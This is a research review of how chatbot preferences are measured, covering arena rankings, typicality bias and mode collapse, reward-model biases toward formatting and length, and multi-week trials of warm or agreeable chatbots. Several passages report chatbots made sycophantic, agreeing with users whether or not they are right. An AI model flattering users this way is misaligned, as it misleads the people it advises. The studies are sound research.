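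Researchers could separate the explanations by writing two final answers in advance and showing the same two to every voter, while varying the earlier answers. A difference in votes then could not come from how well a model had continued the conversation.

Research on individual voters comes closer to the right level of detail. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo's updating rule and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide to what most people prefer.

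Some of the disagreement must come from having so few votes per person. The average voter submitted 59 different prompts, and the study covered 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per voter. Even if every vote were decisive and the opponents' strengths were known, a rating based on six votes would have a standard error of about 347/√6, or 142 Elo points. With so few votes, a model can also lose every one, and its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is then infinitely low unless the software limits it. This may be why two methods applied to the same votes gave such different correlations. Splitting each voter's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

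Gârbacea and colleagues could predict part of the variation between people. A model using the topics and writing style of each person's prompts had an average error of 0.45 on 18 voters it had not seen, compared with 0.69 for guessing the average Elo ratings. But the model did not measure the writing style of the answers, and the study has no record of which chatbots the voters used. Someone who asks about mathematics may prefer a different chatbot from someone who asks for poems because that chatbot is better at mathematics.

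Many arenas cannot give researchers a record of what each voter has read before. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The arena requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so nobody can connect a vote with what the same person read months earlier. This protects privacy and makes the site easy to use in schools, where a national digital skills programme was expected to bring it more than 1.5 million students in 2026.

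Arenas could easily ask visitors which chatbot they use most, without requiring accounts. Researchers could then compare style coefficients between users of different chatbots. They would still not know whether people like a chatbot's style because they use it or use the chatbot because they like its style, unless someone else had chosen each person's chatbot.

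## Familiar wording in preference datasets and its effect on trained models

Style control can adjust for lists and headers because they are easy to count, but ordinary wording can also make a text feel familiar. One measure of this is typicality, which is higher for conventional phrasing because a base model can predict it more easily. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favour typical text even when it is no better, which it calls typicality bias, and that training on the raters' choices makes chatbots repeat themselves.

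### Evidence from preference datasets

If someone asks a chatbot for a joke about coffee many times, it tends to produce the same few jokes, although the base model it came from would have produced a wider range. Researchers call this mode collapse, and most had blamed training methods for it. Zhang and colleagues think that the problem starts in the preference data, and they cite mere exposure and processing fluency as reasons to expect it there. They assume that the reward for answer y to prompt x is

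r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the answer does its job, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The weight α is the size of the typicality bias. If α is positive, raters favour the more predictable of two equally good answers.

Estimating α requires pairs of answers that are equally good. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored individual answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token and used these values in the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and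 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

In these pairs, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of a little over 60 Elo points in an arena. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49. But the rate at which an answer one standard deviation more typical was preferred rose to about 64%, because typicality varied more in the larger set.

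Most preference datasets have no separate score for correctness. For four of them, Zhang and colleagues counted only how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one. They used 2,500 pairs from each dataset and measured likelihood with five base models.

| Dataset | Who chose | How often the preferred answer was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
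| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8% to 61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest figure for TL;DR is compatible with no preference. The figures for UltraFeedback show GPT-4's choices, so they are not evidence about human raters. This count is also weaker evidence than the HelpSteer regression because it does not control for quality.

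### Whether α measures familiarity

Two equally correct answers can differ in usefulness because one is better organised, more complete or closer to what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the measure of true usefulness, and their larger regression adjusts only for correctness. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the same data would allow a stricter test.

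Coherence may be a serious problem for this estimate. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used Zephyr, a small open chatbot, to try to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. For some pairs they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks unlikely words. For others they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, all because of breaks in logic, such as a map showing a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". One of the more predictable stories scored that low. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs.

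Eight pairs are very few, and the researchers chose four of them to be extreme. Still, if unpredictable answers in HelpSteer are also more likely to be muddled, part of α reflects a reasonable preference for answers that make sense.

Length could inflate α too. A model often predicts the later parts of a text more accurately because it has more context, so long answers may have a higher average probability per token. Raters who like long answers would then appear to like typical ones. The HelpSteer regression includes no term for length.

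Even if the answers were equally good in every way, α would not show that raters preferred what was familiar to them personally. Zhang and colleagues describe the base model's probability as a proxy for typicality because such models have learned from a huge amount of text. They check that the result holds with several base models, but they don't know what the raters had read. People who have never used a chatbot might like plain wording as much as people who use one every day, in which case the preference would not be familiarity bias.

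The larger base models generally showed a stronger link between probability and preference. They may be better at recognising typical text, good answers or both, so this pattern does not show whether people preferred familiar wording itself.

Boredom should make annotators favour unusual wording, which would make α negative. The positive estimates suggest that any such novelty bias in HelpSteer was weaker than the combined effect of familiarity and any aspects of quality not measured by the correctness scores.

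### From a small bias to repetitive answers

A chatbot that simply maximised its reward might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the chatbot's probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

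This problem has a known solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Zhang and colleagues put their formula for the reward into this solution. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels because it is equal for all answers to a prompt. The trained chatbot's probabilities are then proportional to

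π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the power γ affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model gives one joke a probability of 0.6 and an equally good joke 0.4. If α is twice β, then γ = 3. The new probabilities are proportional to 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064. Dividing each by their sum of 0.28 gives about 0.77 and 0.23. Without typicality bias, γ would be 1 and the jokes would keep their original probabilities.

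The effect should be strongest for tasks such as creative writing, where many answers are about equally good. When one answer is clearly better, its greater usefulness can outweigh the bias.

The derivation has a problem with units. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average log-probabilities per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. They state which measure the regression uses but do not convert between the two. For an answer of L tokens, the average is the sum divided by L, so the exponent should be

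γ = 1 + α/(βL)

The table applies this correction with α = 0.57 and two values of β from training runs in the formatting study discussed below. The percentages show how often the chatbot would give the more likely of two equally good answers of the same length if the base model gave that answer 60% of the time.

| Length of answer | γ with β = 0.1 | Likelier answer | γ with β = 0.01 | Likelier answer |
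|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token (same as no correction) | 6.7 | 94% | 58 | Almost 100% |
| 25 tokens | 1.23 | 62% | 3.28 | 79% |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 60% | 1.29 | 63% |

Without the correction, the formula predicts almost total collapse at the smaller β. With it, short jokes could still become much more repetitive, while long answers would change less. Because long answers can differ enormously in probability, even an exponent of 1.29 makes the rarest ones much rarer, but the effect is comparable to lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.78, which is far from producing the same answer every time. These figures are rough because developers also scale rewards differently.

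The derivation also uses π_ref for both the base model, which measures typicality in the reward, and the model that training starts from, which appears in the penalty. Developers usually start from a model already trained to imitate example answers. If the two models differ, typicality bias still shifts the chatbot's output towards text that is likely under the base model, but the result is no longer a simple power of one distribution.

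### Narrowing before preference training

The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the claim that typicality bias plays "a central role" in mode collapse. If so, chatbots' answers should become less varied mainly when developers start training on preferences, rather than during the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers.

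Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each of these stages. For the preference stage, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model from each stage wrote very short stories for the same ten prompts, and the researchers used the other family's base model to measure how surprising each word was.

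| Stage | OLMo-2, change in surprise from base model | Zephyr, change in surprise from base model |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO did not increase their predictability further. This is evidence against preference data being the main cause, at least in these two model families. The example answers used for fine-tuning could still have passed on the bias if they came from chatbots already trained on human preferences. A model could also write ten predictable stories that have little in common, so greater predictability does not necessarily mean less variety.

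Each family's final model also had a larger advantage over its own base model in predicting the DPO stories than in predicting stories from the previous training stage. Part of this difference came from a general chatbot style, since it also appeared with the other family's trained model, but part was specific to the family. Preference training therefore seems to have strengthened a house style without making the stories more typical of writing in general, so a base model's probabilities may be a poor measure of how familiar a chatbot's style is to its users.

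Two more studies examine other possible causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that further fine-tuning brings its variety closer to that of the target data. However, it acknowledges that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve typicality bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the narrowing to instruction tuning and finds it in the models' next-token probabilities. This shows where the narrowing appears in the model, but biased preferences could still be one of its causes.

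Zhang and colleagues countered mode collapse by asking the chatbot for several answers along with the probability of each, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This shows that the chatbot can still produce variety, but it does not settle the cause of mode collapse either, because the method could work whatever had narrowed the chatbot's usual answers. The method's effect also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story that it would give less than 10% probability, only 11 of 29 stories were less predictable than their ordinary counterparts.

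### Reward models and common words

A reward model can give higher scores to familiar wording even if its raters did not prefer it. The language model it is built on has already learned which words are common, and this may affect the reward model's scores.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the scores ten open reward models gave to single-token answers with how often each word appears in English. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They did the same for the "best" and "worst" thing ever.

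Positive words are more common than negative ones, so common words could score well as answers about the best thing ever because of their positive tone. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, holding each word's emotional tone constant.

| Question | Models that scored common words significantly higher | The same, adjusted for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
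| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Tone accounts for much of the pattern for "best" but not for "worst". Christian and colleagues compare the part that tone does not explain to the mere exposure effect and suspect that it carries over from the base models. In a separate analysis, reward models built on the same base model ranked words more similarly than their positions on a standard benchmark would predict, which fits the idea that the base models are a source.

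The comparison with mere exposure is only an analogy, because the test does not trace the preference to any rater's experience. One-word answers to an odd question are also very different from ordinary chatbot use. Still, the result makes it harder to study typicality bias through a finished chatbot, because the chatbot's tendency to use common wording may come from the raters, the reward model's own base model, or both.

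### Exaggerated preferences for format and length

Reward models also learn from differences in format between preferred and rejected answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined these differences in several datasets. In about 50,000 arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger.

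To separate format from content, the researchers removed a single formatting feature, such as bold text, from answers and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of 200 pairs, and one of the reward models chose it in 98%. An unbiased judge would have chosen it about half the time, unless the bold text made the answer easier to use.

The researchers then measured how little data it takes to bias a reward model towards lists. A model trained on data without any lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list raised this to 71.5% with 0.14% extra data and 77.5% with 0.7%. A novelty effect in a small batch of votes could plausibly influence a reward model in the same way if the votes all favoured one visible feature.

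The bias grew again when the researchers used these reward models to train chatbots. DPO increased bold text and lists even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither. Methods in which the chatbot repeatedly writes new answers and receives new scores increased them more. After one round with 20,000 prompts, a chatbot trained this way used these features about as much as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and later rounds added more. A chatbot can learn to use lists much more easily than it can become more knowledgeable, so training soon raises its score this way.

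*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which found that reward models favour jargon more than people do, also examined the models' training data. In 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On specially altered answers, people slightly disliked length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness overall (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). This comparison covered only 100 altered pairs per feature, with three people judging each.

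In *From Lists to Emojis*, deleting every example with the unwanted format removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at choosing good answers. A better approach was to give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and train the quality score to have little correlation with the amount of formatting. The reward model's preference for bold text then fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with similar or better results on most kinds of test question. Like style control, this approach assumes that formatting does not help the reader.

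### Training that adjusts for annotators' biases

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build the correction into DPO itself. A developer first names a feature, such as length. The method then estimates how much each annotator favours that feature while it trains the chatbot. The chance that annotator k prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(d(A) − d(B)))

where r is the reward, d is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is the annotator's bias. If a vote goes the way the annotator's bias would predict, the chatbot learns less from it. If an annotator who likes long answers chooses a short one, the chatbot learns more.

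Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot determine the bias that annotators share. Suppose that a long answer beats an otherwise equal short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.0 in the formula. The extra length might be worth 1.0 to the user with no shared bias, 0.3 with a bias of 0.7, or nothing with a bias of 1.0. All three cases predict the same votes, so collecting more votes would not distinguish them.

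In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a bias toward typical text (a positive α) has the same effect on raters' choices as a real benefit from conventional wording. The HelpSteer regression can separate the two only if the correctness score captures everything else that makes an answer good.

Someone therefore has to decide how much of a shared preference to keep. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that cannot be made from the data. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it was before preference training, but a developer can choose another target.

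The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, each with an identifier. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Long answers won about 73% of the time, as did formatted answers against unformatted ones.

| Training method | Average length, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Average length, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 tokens | 310 tokens |
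| Ordinary DPO | 385 tokens | 378 tokens |
| Adjusted, one bias for all annotators | 341 tokens | 344 tokens |
| Adjusted, with individual biases | 335 tokens | 347 tokens |

The adjustment removed about half of the lengthening. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the right amount to remove is unknown. As a check, the researchers measured how much better the trained models predicted new votes when the two answers differed in length than when they didn't. For the smaller model, the adjustment reduced this gap from 13 percentage points under ordinary DPO to 2 or less. For the larger model, the gap fell from 9 points to between 3 and 5.

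Annotators favoured formatting as strongly as length, but ordinary DPO did not measurably increase formatting in either model. The strength of a preference in the votes is therefore a poor guide to how much training will change a chatbot. Correcting for one feature can also increase another. An older method that penalises only length, at its published strength, cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting to 70%, from 58% before preference training.

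The votes do determine the differences between annotators, provided that enough annotators judge the same pairs. When the researchers simulated votes with known biases, their estimates for individual annotators correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher. This could help detect familiarity bias. The method also accepts continuous features, so a researcher could use an answer's typicality and estimate a separate α for each annotator. If α were higher among annotators who had read more chatbot answers, a benefit shared by all readers could not explain the difference. Randomly assigning annotators to read different amounts would be an even better test.

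### Predictable text and AI raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers, which could create a feedback loop. If training makes a model write more predictably and also rate predictable writing higher, its ratings will push the next model to write even more predictably. This concern is reasonable, since Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did.

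The researchers tested it with the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr models. At every stage of training, each model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out position effects, and estimated how much a story's predictability raised its chance of winning, holding length constant.

Training made the models' own writing much more predictable but barely changed their preference for the predictable story when they were asked which story was better. According to the best estimates, no judge's preference grew by as much as one percentage point. The upper limit on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

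This is somewhat reassuring about feedback from AI raters, but the evidence is limited. Both families are small, and the study used only ten prompts. Each pair also compared stories from different stages of training, so a judge that liked later-stage stories for some other reason would seem to like predictable ones. The result is about whether the preference grew during training, so it does not rule out one that was already in the base model. OLMo-2's base model did lean towards predictable stories, by about 2.5 points.

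The trained models failed more obviously when asked which text was "more creative" instead of "better". As a check, the researchers had the models choose between a story and the same words in random order. Both base models usually chose the story, but every trained model failed. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All the models passed when asked which text was better. A developer who asks a small model to reward creativity might therefore reward incoherent text.

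AI raters and people can have opposite preferences about the same text. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) paired product advertisements written by people with versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-4 had to recommend one of the two products, it chose the one it had described 88% of the time. The researchers also asked research assistants which description they preferred, without telling them who had written each one.

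| Comparison | Chose human text | Chose AI text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 185 | 94 | 42 |
| Products, GPT-4 | 138 | 59 | 17 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 100 | 114 | 35 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 88 | 167 | 24 |

Of those with a preference, 70% chose the human-written advertisement over GPT-4's. If chatbot prose is more typical than human prose, as the results for OLMo-2 and Zephyr suggest, typicality bias predicts the opposite. For scientific abstracts, 65% preferred GPT-4's version, so any such bias must depend heavily on the task or be weak enough for other qualities to outweigh it.

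Laurito and colleagues call the human part of their study preliminary, because it was small and relied on research assistants instead of real shoppers. They did not measure typicality, so the human advertisements may have been as conventional as the AI ones. They also noticed that one of their prompts produced overstated descriptions, which people could dislike even if the wording was familiar.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on this bias in AI judges and found that models share a large preference for AI-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Using a rival company's model as the rater would therefore probably not remove the bias. Having people rate a sample of the same answers would at least show where human and AI judges disagree, as they did over the advertisements.

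## Trials that expose people to a chatbot for weeks

Preference datasets rarely record what raters had read before they chose. Researchers who run a trial over several weeks have more control, because they decide which chatbot each person uses and how often. Most of these trials concern friendship and personal advice, because the researchers worry about users becoming attached to chatbots. Very few of the trials end with a pairwise comparison.

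### Early trials with one chatbot

In a 2021 study, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, a chatbot older than ChatGPT, seven times over three weeks. Participants' attraction to the chatbot and sense of intimacy with it fell from one conversation to the next. The researchers interpreted this as a novelty effect, because Mitsuku became predictable after the first conversation and people enjoyed the later ones less.

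In *Connect With Me*, people used a chatbot every day for two weeks. Their average daily use fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, and most of the drop came by the third day. The decline may have been a novelty effect, but people can also spend less time on a chatbot because they have learned how to use it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that Croes and Antheunis had no control group. Croes and Antheunis's participants may have tired of the questionnaires as much as of Mitsuku. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to 21 days of either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games as a control. They found no significant overall effect on people's social lives, but they did not set out to measure whether people tired of Replika's style, which would require a trial with at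 least two styles.

### Five degrees of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared five versions of the chatbot Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how warmly they treated the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have life experiences and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

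Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained the vector, another list of numbers, so that adding it to the activations at one layer made warm answers more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get the five versions. They used a vector instead of a simpler written instruction because users can override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, warmth shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale in chatbots with written instructions, but by less than 0.25 in the steered model.

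Steering did little damage to the model's abilities. On most of 12 standard tests, its scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But the warmer versions were also more sycophantic and agreed with users more often, whether or not the users were right. On a test of sycophancy, scores rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of multipliers. The trial therefore varied warmth and agreement together.

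Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues chose at random which version of the chatbot each person used, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether they discussed personal topics or debated government policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. About 91% of those who started reached the last day, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

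Another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the versions. About 87% of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later, without talking to the chatbot in between.

### A lead that shrank from both sides

In the first session, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps between the first and twentieth sessions, these changes add up to 6.8 points, which accounts for all of the shrinkage.

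The fall in ratings looks like a novelty effect, and the rise looks like growing acceptance of a style that people initially liked less, as the mere-exposure effect would predict. Boredom with the study cannot explain both changes, because it should have lowered the ratings of every version.

Strictly, random assignment only justifies attributing the difference between the two trends, 0.36 points a session, to style. If something else had raised everyone's ratings by 0.19 a session, the cold style would have had no effect on the trend and the warm style would have lowered ratings by 0.36 a session. If something else had lowered everyone's ratings by 0.17, the warm style would have had no effect and the cold style would have raised ratings by 0.36. The simplest reading is that other factors changed ratings little and style caused both trends.

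The helpfulness ratings are evidence against the possibility that people came to like the warm versions less because they discovered that the advice was poor. Averaged over the month, the warm versions scored only 0.22 points higher than the cold ones for helpfulness (95% interval −1.85 to 2.29), and that difference did not change significantly over time. The scale was sensitive enough to detect another change, a fall of 0.28 points a session in the helpfulness of personal conversations relative to conversations about policy.

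Personal conversations also lost their early appeal. They began 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates but lost 0.22 points a session, so by the twentieth session they were about 1.6 points less engaging. Participants chose from menus of 25 topics and may have picked their favourites first, which could explain some of the decline. It would not explain why the warm versions' lead shrank, because people assigned to the cold versions chose from the same menus.

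The warm style wasn't entirely new to the participants. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a multiplier of 0.28. People found the version at 0.5 most engaging, and the warmest version did worse. The trial controlled four weeks of exposure but not earlier chatbot use, so people may have liked moderate warmth partly because it was close to what they were used to. If so, the decline in its appeal was due more to boredom with a familiar manner than to novelty wearing off.

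### Whether votes would have changed too

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers use for training overestimate people's long-term approval of warm chatbots. This is true of the ratings they collected, in which warm chatbots lost more than half of their initial lead. It is less clear whether this is true of pairwise comparisons, because each participant used and rated only one chatbot.

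Adaptation-level theory holds that people judge a thing against the average of what they have encountered before. If so, the same ratings could arise without any change in which chatbot people prefer. Suppose the warm chatbot is worth 56, the cold one is worth 45, and everyone starts with a standard of 50. Over the month, each group's standard moves towards the value of its own chatbot.

| | Warm chatbot (worth 56) | Cold chatbot (worth 45) | Gap |
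|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first session | 50 | 50 | |
| Judgment, first session | +6 | −5 | 11 |
| Standard, twentieth session | 53.2 | 46.4 | |
| Judgment, twentieth session | +2.8 | −1.4 | 4.2 |

The gap between the groups shrinks, as it did in the trial. But anyone who then saw both chatbots would judge them by the same standard, and the warm one would still be ahead by 11 (56 − 45). The stable helpfulness ratings also fit this account, because the two versions started with equal helpfulness ratings and had no gap to close.

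On the other account, people really came to like the warm style less, and their votes would change. As a rough illustration, suppose that ratings of each chatbot follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented figure. A lead of 11 points would then win about 65% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 108 Elo points. If a month with the warm chatbot lowered its users' ratings of it by 3.2 points, it would win about 61% of their votes, or 77 Elo points. The lead would fall all the way to 4 points only among people who had spent a month with each style, which nobody in the trial had done.

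### Attachment without liking

While the warm versions became less engaging, people became more attached to their chatbots. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and faster for the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect that loss more than steadily growing attachment.

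At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In all, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice those in the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the comparison is only suggestive. On average, the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions of the chatbot.

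People who had used a warm version for a month were more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, by 5.83 points out of 100. A single session had no significant effect a month later. People can become more willing to use AI while finding a product's style less appealing. For 23% of participants, the estimated trend in liking was downward while the trend in attachment was upward, but most participants (59% across all five versions) had a rising trend in liking.

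A developer who tracked only how often people came back could therefore miss a decline in how much they enjoyed the chatbot. Ratings after each conversation would show the decline, at least for warmth.

### Agreeable chatbots

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o to study sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used written instructions to create a sycophantic version that supported the user's views, a neutral one that took no side, and a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

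In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with all three versions, labeled only Model A, B and C, for three exchanges each. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the one-third expected by chance. The order in which they tried the versions had no detectable effect. People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

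This experiment measures liking of a style and is closer to an arena vote than most others in this area, but it shows only a first choice. Since chatbots tend to agree with their users anyway, people may have chosen the style they knew. Ibrahim and colleagues have a little evidence against that from a separate experiment with 391 people, in which the sycophantic version got higher ratings for emotional support than the neutral one. How often participants used AI did not significantly affect the ratings. If familiarity were the main reason for the preference, frequent users should have shown more of it. However, frequency of use is a crude measure of exposure to one style, and 391 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

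In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants either to one of the three chatbot versions, for 12 conversations about personal problems, or to a group without a chatbot. Each week, people in the chatbot groups said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The comparison measures willingness to use AI, since the alternative was a person and not another chatbot.

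In ratings after each conversation, people reported feeling increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions, with a steeper increase for the sycophantic one. Their other ratings, including how good they felt afterwards, stayed level or fell slightly. The sycophantic version thus kept its advantage for three weeks and widened it in how understood people felt.

Kirk and colleagues found the opposite on a similar measure. In their trial, feeling understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with the warm versions, even though those versions were also sycophantic. The two trials differed in country, model, topics and frequency of conversation, so any explanation is a guess. Perhaps agreement feels specific to each new problem, while jokes and invented life experiences become predictable after a week or two. Or perhaps the other trial's 12 conversations were too few for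 people to become bored. Kirk and colleagues' result does not show that every style people like at first loses its appeal.

### Choosing AI over a person

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human.

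| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The question was about willingness to use AI at all. A participant could have grown tired of ChatGPT's style and still answered that they would talk to an AI about personal matters, so the trial provides no evidence about how people respond to that style. A month of non-personal conversations changed almost nothing, which shows that the subject of the conversations mattered more than the amount of contact.

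The personal-topic and non-personal-topic groups already differed by 11.4 points at the start. With about 327 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, having excluded many for missing surveys or daily conversations. Different sorts of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial answers, which helps but may not remove the whole problem.

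They had also run two experiments on the immediate effect of a conversation. People chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Based on the published group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the stranger group had already chosen AI before the conversation. The share choosing AI therefore rose by only about 2 points after people talked to an AI, but fell by about 17 points after they talked to a stranger. The shift away from AI in the stranger group explains more of the gap than any liking for AI that grew with exposure.

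### Ratings that rise with use

Several trials found that opinions of a chatbot improved over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots had information about the user from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. In every group, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful and to feel closer to it. Repeated use contributed more to these changes than personal information did.

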